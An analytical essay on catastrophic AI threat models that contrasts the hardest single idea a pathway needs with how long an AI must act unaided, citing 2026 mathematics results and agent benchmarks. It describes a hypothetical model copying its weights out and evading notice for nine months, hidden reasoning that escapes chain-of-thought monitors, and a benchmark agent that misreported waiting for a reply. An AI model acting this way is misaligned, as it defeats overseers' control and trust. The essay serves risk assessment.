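# Depth of insight and duration of autonomy in catastrophic AI threat models

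## Threat models and the two kinds of demand they make

A catastrophic AI threat model describes, step by step, how an AI system could cause harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic that kills millions or a permanent loss of human control over events. Researchers, AI companies and governments write these models to decide which abilities to test for and which precautions to take. The models differ a great deal in what they require of the AI. In some, the AI has to find one idea that no person has found, and people do everything else. In others, it needs no new idea but has to keep working for weeks or months without help. A test of one of these abilities may be a poor measure of the other.

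### Basic terms

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Bales compares this to NASA's planning for space missions, where engineers look for failures plausible enough to explore or guard against, without trying to prove that they will happen. A threat model is therefore not a forecast, and a reader can take one seriously while thinking it improbable.

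Writers set different thresholds for "catastrophe". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as a catastrophe, while Bales means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The choice matters because killing several million people may require much less of an AI than ending civilization.

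A pathway is one sequence of steps within a threat model, from a capability to a catastrophe. Chin's pathway for biological weapons runs from a hazard (a model with the relevant knowledge) through an event (someone releases a biological agent) to a consequence (mass injury and death). Chin prefers "risk pathway modeling" to "threat modeling" because the older term implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. Bales and many other writers on AI use "threat model" whether or not there is an attacker.

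An AI agent is an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. This definition is close to the glossary entry in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. Actions include creating files, using websites and delegating work to other agents. A language model alone only turns inputs into outputs. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools, permissions and a loop in which it picks a step, takes it, looks at the result and repeats.

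A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, to inform decisions about its risks. If a model turns out to give substantial help with cyberattacks, for instance, its developer may add safeguards or hold back the release. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists both threat modeling and capability evaluations among risk management practices. An evaluator needs a threat model to know which ability to test for, and the threat model stays speculative until someone has tested for that ability.

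### One answer, or many months

Two invented cases show how far apart the requirements can lie.

Suppose a person asks a model for a fast way to factor very large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of the world's encrypted traffic. The model works for an hour and returns four pages. The person tests the method on a number whose factors they already know, sees that it works, and can now read messages that banks and governments believe are secret. The model's part ended with the four pages, and people do everything after that. The model used no tools, kept no memory of the exchange and had no plan of its own.

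Suppose instead that a model self-exfiltrates, meaning that it copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to rented computers outside its developer's control. It then has to earn money, pay for the computers, move whenever a provider closes an account, and avoid notice for nine months while it gathers resources. A competent system administrator with some business sense would know how to do each of these things. The hard part is doing all of them in a workable order with nobody to correct mistakes, because an error in the fourth month can end the attempt even if the first three went well.

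The encryption case requires depth of insight, which measures how hard it is to find the most difficult single idea in a pathway, regardless of how long the rest takes. The runaway case requires duration of autonomy, which measures how long, and over how many dependent steps, an AI system must act correctly without human help. Some pathways require both, and some require little of either. A long run is not necessarily dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a process can run for a long time under tight constraints, while one brief action can have lasting consequences.

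Public assessments use duration to gauge risk. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report found that, as of February 2026, agents could not act autonomously for long enough to make loss-of-control scenarios real, though that length of time was growing rapidly. This was a reasonable way to judge the runaway case, but the finding offers no reassurance about the encryption case, where the AI acts for an hour.

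### Where the distinction comes from

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) is the best-known attempt to rank AI systems by time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that does most cognitive work as well as people. Ngo, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, thought AGI had become less and less useful as a single threshold, so he proposed a scale. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-second AGI can recognize objects in images and spot ungrammatical sentences. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and do most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-day AGI can develop new apps and run scientific experiments. A one-year AGI can do nearly everything, because longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always break down into parts that can be done without understanding the whole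 project.

The scale rests on Ngo's view that staying coherent over time is a very hard problem, one that people still struggle with. Ngo argued that it should be harder for language models because the longer they work, the further they get from the situations in their training. Long training tasks also take more computing power and yield less data.

This scale accounts for depth only through the time a task takes. Ngo's examples for one month include founding a startup, which takes steady execution, and making novel scientific discoveries, which may depend on a single idea. A commenter objected to grouping such different tasks together. A person would need a month to summarize a 10,000-page book, and could also spend a month on original research into a new kind of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. The commenter expected language models to manage the summary soon, but the research only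 after new algorithmic breakthroughs. The commenter also said that if GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could not answer a string theory question in five minutes, it probably could not do so in a thousand years.

Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once. He still expected these abilities to arrive closer together than one would guess without the scale, partly because an expert who spends a month on a summary also explores a web of new concepts. Even if we set aside the commenter's forecast about language models, it raised the question of whether the time a person needs is a good proxy for the difficulty of the idea. That is an empirical matter, and the answer could differ between fields.

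In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term goals by when people can judge the work. Engineers, architects and artists have short-term goals because they make a product that others can evaluate on its own merits. Leaders of companies and countries have long-term goals because nobody can judge their strategies with confidence until someone has carried them out. The distinction has little to do with how long the work takes. A scientific paper may take years and still count as short-term, because readers can assess it once it exists.

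Barak and Edelman used the contrast to argue against AI takeover. They imagined a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. Large social systems are chaotic, they argued, so beyond some horizon even a much more intelligent planner predicts no better than simple rules of thumb. They concluded that AI would make a far better engineer than chief executive, and that people with short-term AI tools could hold their own against an AI with long-term plans. They also cited cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors, though the executives earned three times as much. Those figures describe Swedish men within the ordinary human range, so they are weak evidence about machines well outside it. Critics also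 replied that developers might end up with long-term planners without wanting them, and that nobody knew how to extract a safe short-term component from such a system.

Their essay left out people who use AI to develop more lethal weapons. That omission matters a lot here, because a system with only short-term goals in their sense could still produce the four pages on factoring.

A related debate concerns agency. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, one of several arguments that *Threat Model Literature Review* sets out in steps, is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some important tasks, such as scientific research or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, meaning that they use models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. And they are strategically aware, meaning that those models cover the effects of gaining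 power over people. Carlsmith's argument consists of six claims, from the feasibility of such systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and he estimated a probability of about 5% that all six would hold by 2070.

Writers on narrower AI asked whether the AI itself has to have the planning ability and the awareness. A government agency could supply both, choose when to act and when to hide, and use the AI only for expertise. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no agency of its own, and its makers spent years on the operation. If people can supply what the AI lacks, a catastrophe could come as soon as the expertise exists, before any AI can sustain a long plan. The people and the AI together would still have all three of Carlsmith's properties, but it matters in practice which properties the AI has and which the people have. Human planners have to recruit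 and talk to one another, which police and intelligence services could detect, but a test of the AI alone would show no dangerous autonomy.

Others doubted the reverse case, in which a narrow system does sustained harm by itself. Training depends on feedback, and it is hard to see how a developer would train a system on whether an act of extortion leads to an arrest months later. But a system might learn to reason by training on tasks with quick feedback, then apply that skill over longer periods.

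By 2025 people were putting numbers on the duration argument. *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leaves misuse aside and assumes that an AI acting autonomously would need to do at least one year of skilled human labor to cause a catastrophe, defined as 100 million deaths or worse. The AI would then need a time horizon of about 2,000 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take skilled humans that long with a 50% success rate. Models at the time had a time horizon of about two hours, which was doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would take about five years.

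A commenter thought a catastrophe in the next six months just as unlikely but rejected the reasoning. The commenter pointed out that writing a billion words of fiction also takes a person more than a year, yet an AI does not need a one-year horizon to do it. The commenter argued that the relevant measure is the "irreducible time horizon", the longest stretch of work that nobody can break into shorter pieces, and that it was not obvious any task has an irreducible horizon of a year. In the commenter's example, a coordinated cyberattack on infrastructure worldwide might kill 100 million people without containing any especially long subtask. The main obstacles listed included programming skill, access to unmonitored computing power, and the ability to follow a reasonable plan without blundering. This limited objection seems right. Total labor does not measure the depth of the hardest idea or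 the length of the longest unbroken effort, but the post's five-year buffer depends on treating it as a measure of that length.

### How existing classifications sort the pathways

Most published classifications sort catastrophic risks by features other than depth of insight and duration of autonomy. Of those Chin reviews, one uses timing (before or after deployment) and cause (external or internal), and another uses the level of the AI and whose agency is involved (human, machine, several parties or none). Chin's own scheme has seven dimensions.

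| Dimension | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate misuse from accident |
| Competency | An AI that succeeds at something unwanted from one that fails at something wanted |
| Entity | Risks from humans, from AIs, and from the two combined |
| Polarity | One agent from many interacting agents |
| Linearity | A direct causal chain from feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | Harm to those involved from harm that spills over to others |
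| Order | Direct effects from knock-on effects |

These dimensions help in choosing countermeasures, as Chin intends. For example, customer checks suit deliberate misuse, and accident analysis suits unintended failures. But the dimensions don't measure how difficult the AI's contribution is, so a plot that follows a published recipe for a weapon would get the same seven values as one that needs an entirely new design.

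Sienicki and Sienicki come closer. They describe autonomous systems by capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence, and write the potential for consequential action as Π = g(C, A, X, P, S), deliberately leaving g unspecified. Persistence, the duration and continuity of an AI-driven process, overlaps with duration of autonomy. Capability is broader than depth of insight because it includes communication and organization as well as scientific reasoning. They warn that strong performance on a reasoning task does not show that a system can plan or execute reliably, which is a good reason to treat the two separately.

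Some threat models fit poorly into any scheme based on the abilities of one AI. In Bales's polycrisis model, disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms make each other worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. No single discovery is necessary, and Bales assumes that AI agents will not pursue goals without limit. Such a pathway does not need much depth or duration, and little else about it can be described in those terms.

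### Five questions for every pathway

The terms depth and duration are too coarse to sort pathways by themselves. The debates above suggest five more specific questions.

1. How hard is the hardest idea? This concerns the single most difficult step, whatever the total amount of work. A pathway may use only what specialists already know, or it may have to wait for a discovery.

2. Is there a checker? A checker is any cheap and reliable way to tell whether a proposed answer is right, such as a proof checker or a test suite. The factoring method has one, because anybody can multiply the factors together and compare. A model can then guess wrongly many times at little cost, and its user does not have to trust it. Barak and Edelman's corporate strategies have none.

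3. How many dependent steps follow? A step is dependent if it can go wrong because an earlier one did. A billion words of unconnected stories contain a great many steps and hardly any dependence, whereas the runaway model cannot pay for its computers in June if it lost its income in May.

4. Who carries them out, the AI or people? A pathway may be long and still require little autonomy, if people do the long part. Their skill, numbers and willingness then become the limit.

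5. How long is the AI exposed to being noticed? In the encryption case the model's provider has one conversation in which to notice anything. In the runaway case cloud companies, banks and investigators have nine months, although the model may get better at hiding as it goes. Human accomplices run a separate risk of discovery, which can last much longer than the AI's own.

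## Depth of insight: what makes a single step hard

Depth of insight depends only on the hardest idea in a pathway, so an evaluator needs to measure how hard an idea is to find. The main candidate measures are the time experts have already spent looking for it, the chance that a single attempt finds it, and the amount of reasoning that must happen in sequence. These measures can differ widely for the same problem.

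### Time already spent by experts

Famous open problems are the easiest to grade, because able people have failed to solve them for so long that a specialist probably could not find the answer in an afternoon. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859, and nobody proved it until November 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. It had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

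The years it took to find an idea don't measure how much work went into finding it, so an idea can look deep only because few people have looked for it. This makes depth especially hard to judge in threat models. Few people have openly tried to invent a worse pathogen, for example, so nobody has a count of failed attempts.

The time people have spent on a problem may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of Riemann's statement. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it instead drew out hidden connections between old ones. The more than 160 years of failure therefore partly reflected how hard it is for people to see links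 between distant techniques.

Forecasters did badly too. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before one appeared. He adds that many of them do not update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than their forecasts showed, though nowhere near 2026.

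### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Rarity is the chance, p, that one attempt at a problem succeeds. It suits AI better than expert time does, because a user can run the same model on the same problem thousands of times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. The chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is 0.9999 raised to the power 10,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 30,000 attempts, it rises to about 95%. If each attempt cost a dollar, spending $30,000 would very likely produce an idea that the model almost never has in a single attempt.

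Independence is a strong assumption, since copies of one model share blind spots. Suppose that a model has no chance of solving half of a set of problems, and a 2 in 10,000 chance per attempt of solving each of the others. The average chance is still 1 in 10,000, but 30,000 attempts at each problem would solve only about half of the set, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

Rarity also depends on the model and its starting materials. A hint, a related proof or a better model can raise p a great deal, so a measurement applies only to one problem, one model and one set of starting materials. A failed attempt may also produce something useful. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed,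 but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeros of Riemann's zeta function that satisfy the hypothesis.

### How a checker lets search replace insight

The figures of 63% and 95% are the chances that at least one attempt is right, but someone still has to identify it. Among 30,000 attempts, about three are right. With a perfect checker, the user can discard the rest automatically. Without one, the user has to judge 30,000 plausible documents, which may take more expertise than solving the problem directly.

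An imperfect checker may not be enough to identify a rare right answer. Suppose that three of 30,000 answers are right, and that the checker accepts all three but also 1% of the wrong ones. About 300 wrong answers then pass, so an answer that passes has only about a 1% chance of being right. For even odds, the checker can accept no more than about one wrong answer in 10,000. In general, its false acceptance rate has to be about as low as the success rate, so rarer ideas need a more accurate checker.

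Checking each step, rather than only the finished answer, can turn a problem that seems to require a rare flash of insight into a modest search. If a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, the chance of getting all four right in one go is 1 in 10,000. A user who can test only the finished answer therefore needs 10,000 attempts on average, while one who can test each step needs about ten attempts per step, or 40 in all.

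In mathematics, people and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check both single steps and whole proofs. Its core program, the kernel, tests every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of how its author found the argument. But Lean checks only whether a step is valid, and a true lemma, or intermediate result, may not help prove the theorem. The figure of 40 attempts is therefore optimistic for real proofs, where a person or AI system has to guess which lemmas will help.

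Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at AI research. The argument is strong where tests are as quick and reliable as a Lean check, but weaker where each test takes a laboratory and several weeks, because nobody can run 30,000 of them.

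### Reasoning that has to happen in sequence

More attempts do not help if each step needs the result of the one before. If each locked box contains the key to the next, a thousand people take as long to open the last box as one person does. The number of steps that must be done in sequence is therefore another measure of difficulty, and computer scientists have a precise version of it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind applied it to language models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to know how much reasoning a model can do without leaving a readable trace. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. That token joins the input for the next pass. Results from a late layer can reach an early layer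 only through a token, so a long sequence of reasoning has to go through the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a network can do without readable intermediate steps. To count the steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Since many circuits can compute the same function, they define the depth of a network by the shallowest:

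Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C of size polynomial in S, of the longest path in C.

Here f is the function the network computes and S is the number of parameters in the network. The limit on size excludes giant tables that list the answer to every possible input. For a language model, the researchers then mark the readable points, usually the input and output tokens, and take the greatest depth between them.

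They illustrate the count with a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer contributes two steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second contributes four, because it also needs two rounds of addition to sum four numbers in pairs. The output layer contributes three, for a total of nine.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, at the longest text each model accepts. The bound for the larger model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. A more efficient circuit might do the same work in fewer steps, and a trained model may not use all the depth it has. The researchers also released a program that computes such bounds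 in a few seconds but overestimates them by about 28%.

Other designs allow much more hidden reasoning. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width of the network's internal states, and the formulas show how the bound grows.

| Design | Growth of the bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
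| Transformer whose chain of thought consists of unreadable internal states | L × (length of the chain) × (log T + log D) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

The measure applies to models, and depth of insight applies to ideas. If an idea requires more sequential steps than a model can take without writing them out, it should leave something in the chain of thought. A provider who reads that text then has a chance to notice, even if the whole conversation lasts an hour. This holds only while the text is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as readable is a judgment call, and that developers could in principle train a model to hide information in innocent-looking text.

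The number of sequential steps is the weakest of the candidate measures of insight. Adding up a long column of figures one by one takes many steps but no ideas, and a decisive idea may take few steps once somebody thinks of trying it. The measure does show how far parallel search can go. If widely believed conjectures hold, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time have no shallow circuit, so ten thousand simultaneous attempts at them cannot replace one long one. Planning in a standard model of step-by-step decisions is one of these problems.

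For most threat models, rarity is the most useful measure because it can be converted into a price by multiplying the number of attempts needed by the cost of each. Expert time is a rough substitute when nobody has run the attempts.

### Knowledge, length of output and judgment

A model that can recite a published method has knowledge and may be dangerous, but it has not discovered anything. One test for insight is whether a competent specialist who had read all the relevant papers would still fail. By this test, the quasi-Riemann proof required deep insight, even though all of its ingredients were in the literature.

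Depth is hard to distinguish from breadth when the relevant literature is larger than anyone can master. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No specialist has a working knowledge of all of it. Some of what looks like depth to people may be breadth, which language models have in abundance.

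Length is an even worse guide to difficulty, because proofs of the same theorems can differ enormously in length. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the short version and found no errors. Alpöge's claim that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real figure as about 60,000.

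An AI can also produce a long output without discovering anything. Anthropic says Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days of largely autonomous work to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s. The translation and organization were remarkable, but the central ideas already existed.

Judgment differs from insight in that a judgment task has no clear, fast test of success. Choosing between two respectable research projects, for example, may require no new idea, but nobody learns for years whether the choice was right.

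### The mathematics of autumn 2026

"Brief deep reasoning" fairly describes the invented factoring case, in which a model thinks for an hour, mostly alone, and returns the hard idea. Whether it fits the real discoveries of autumn 2026 depends on how people and AI systems produced them. The details below on Navier–Stokes come from OpenAI. Those on the Riemann hypothesis come mainly from Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the geometry of many-dimensional shapes, come from Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (2026).

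| Result | Length of the work | Who did it | What people contributed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 88 hours | About 10,000 agents at once | Choice of problems, prompts, transfer of findings between groups | Lean, after 17 more hours |
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks on the published timeline | One mathematician with Claude | The starting idea and expert guidance | Lean, with several independent checkers |
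| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Undisclosed | An unnamed OpenAI model | Undisclosed | Lean |

**Navier–Stokes.** On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The researchers ran a new internal model on all the open ones, plus some easier problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

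The agents first succeeded on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that such a fluid can break down with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes to be the best prospect, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the answer had received this kind of guidance. Staff also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

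The solution is a vortex under a smooth outside force that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up until the fluid's speed becomes unbounded. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours of the run, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or around 13 million each, which is as much text as a hundred novels. No single chain of reasoning can have lasted longer than 88 hours, so nearly all of the work happened in parallel. "Wide search" describes the run much better than "brief deep reasoning", though the search may well have included deep steps.

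The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and built on one another's results, so they were not independent, and we can't infer from the run that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The Euler solution matters more for measuring depth, because once the agents had it, the remaining gap to Navier–Stokes was smaller. Problems that look as if they need one giant leap may be solvable in smaller steps if somebody finds a suitable intermediate result.

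OpenAI's Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the written proof is sound. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that shows the two do not correspond. A mathematician who wants to learn the idea from the written proof therefore cannot rely on the machine check.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI published on October 6 and ends on November 16. The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, which uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and he and Claude came to consider chains of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another.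 Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, so a sum up to a million would use a thousand lifts.

That suggestion is one line long, and Alpöge singles it out as the one that would most astonish other mathematicians. It is the best candidate in these results for a single deep step. But Alpöge had prepared for the problem since his student days, chose the direction, and spent weeks developing the question until the suggestion made sense. Claude then went well beyond what he could follow in detail. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. A malicious user would have to find a comparable expert or work without one.

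Torres reports that most of OpenAI's 377 October results came from a single prompt each, so the human contribution to them may have been little more than the question. In that respect they are closer to the factoring case. But one prompt can start a long run by many agents, so the number of prompts doesn't show how long the work took.

The Riemann proof was checked unusually thoroughly. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and that dozens of people had compiled the code. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. On the day of the announcement, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) had results from most of the main checks.

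Yet Maier notes that as of November 22, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. This matters a great deal to mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem holds. Someone who wanted to read other people's messages would not care, because with a good checker, people can use an answer that no one understands.

**The polynomial Hirsch conjecture.** A polyhedron's corners and edges form a network, and its diameter is the number of edges needed to get between the two corners farthest apart. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* how Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a polyhedron whose diameter was 1.05 times the limit. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in the numbers of faces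 and dimensions always bounds the diameter, and they disagreed about the likely answer. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a 57-page proof that no polynomial does.

This was a deep result as measured by expert time. But Faisal reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human steering. The proof would look the same whether one model found the construction in an hour or thousands of agents needed a month.

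## Duration of autonomy: what makes a long task long

A model that has escaped its developer's control, unlike one that only has to deliver a proof, has to keep acting correctly for as long as it stays outside that control. How hard that is depends on what makes the task long, and the common measures of length often give different results.

### What "long" can mean

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, list five quantities that people call the length of a task:

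- the minimum number of actions it requires
- the number of milestones, meaning stages that someone can check separately
- the depth of the dependency chain, meaning the number of stages on the longest path where each stage needs the one before
- the running time of the agent
- the amount of history, such as earlier messages and results, that the model has to carry

Making a hundred unrelated renamings in a codebase is a lot of work, but the steps hardly depend on one another. Moving a product to a new database format may take only four stages, each of which has to fit the one before. Counting commands doesn't capture this difference either, because a single command can change hundreds of files.

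*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. This minimum depends only on the task, while the number of actions an agent actually takes also depends on how well it performs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, but these extra operations do not increase the task's intrinsic horizon.

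The main example is an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but the agent made only two changes to the outside world, the new account name and the misdirected message, and both were mistakes.

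Running time also depends on the software around the model. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same programming projects in two agent frameworks, the programs that give a model its tools and call it repeatedly. The average run took 2.7 hours in one framework and 7.5 hours in the other, although the number of turns (1,891 and 1,970) and the scores were nearly the same.

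The time horizon, which the testing organization METR popularized, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that time for each task and then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. Using human time makes very different tasks comparable, but two tasks that each take a person a day can still differ in all five quantities above.

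The depth of the dependency chain matters most for threat models. A runaway model might spend most of its nine months idle while its rented computers keep running, but it can't avoid the chain of payments, moves and new accounts.

### How small errors add up

In the simplest model of a long task, an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins everything. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. To find the length at which this chance has fallen to some level s, set p^n = s and take logarithms:

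n = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% chance of completing the task, this formula gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that single-step tests can make progress look slower than it is. The gain from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on such a test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. When errors are rare, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

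An agent can attempt far fewer steps if it needs better than even odds of completing them all. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, but a 99% chance of completing only about ten. Suppose that the runaway model's nine months contain 10,000 steps that all have to go right. At 99.9% accuracy, its chance of success is about 1 in 22,000. To have even odds, it would need an error rate of no more than about one in 14,000 steps.

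In real tasks, an agent can usually recover from some mistakes, for example by noticing a failed payment and sending it again. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage, it succeeds as often as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

### Comparing long runs with short ones

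If agents fail more often on longer tasks, the cause may be nothing more than this arithmetic. Peng and colleagues propose a way to find out whether there is more to it. An evaluator divides the task into stages, starts the agent at each stage with all the earlier work correctly done, and measures how often it succeeds. Multiplying those rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task. The evaluator then lets the same agent do the whole task in one run and compares the results. The horizon residual is

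Γ = ln(expected success / observed success).

In their example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from correct code. The expected rate for all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If the agent completes the whole job only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero means ordinary compounding accounts for all the failures. A negative residual means the agent does better on the whole job than expected from its separate stages, perhaps because it learns from feedback or recovers from mistakes.

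The residual can also be split by stage. If the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the third stage accounts for the largest share, although the problem may have started earlier. A positive residual does not identify the cause. The agent may have lost track of the goal, damaged code it needed later, or skipped a check. The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the task, since a list of stages can reveal part of the plan. Peng and colleagues found no published study that carried out the whole procedure, but two benchmarks come close.

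*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. In one condition, agents tried to fix each bug in code that already contained the developers' fixes for the earlier ones. In another, they worked on the code as their own earlier attempts had left it. The average success rate per bug, over seven models in three setups, was 58.9% in the first condition and 36.5% in the second.

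The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since GPT-5.5 solved 61% of the first bugs in a chain, 70% of the second and 76% of the third when it started from correct code. When it worked on its own code instead, it solved 63%, 41% and 28%. In the basic setup, agents failed 663 times on a second or third bug, and in 318 of those cases the same model had solved the same bug from correct code. Where the researchers could trace such a failure to one file, the earlier fix had done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much.

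The success rate for whole chains, however, fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. This gives a rough residual of ln(20 / 17), or 0.16, far below the 1.41 in the example. The drop is probably small because an agent can complete a chain only if it fixed the earlier bugs correctly, which means it inherited sound code. Most of the drop in the per-bug success rate comes from chains in which the agent had already failed on an earlier bug.

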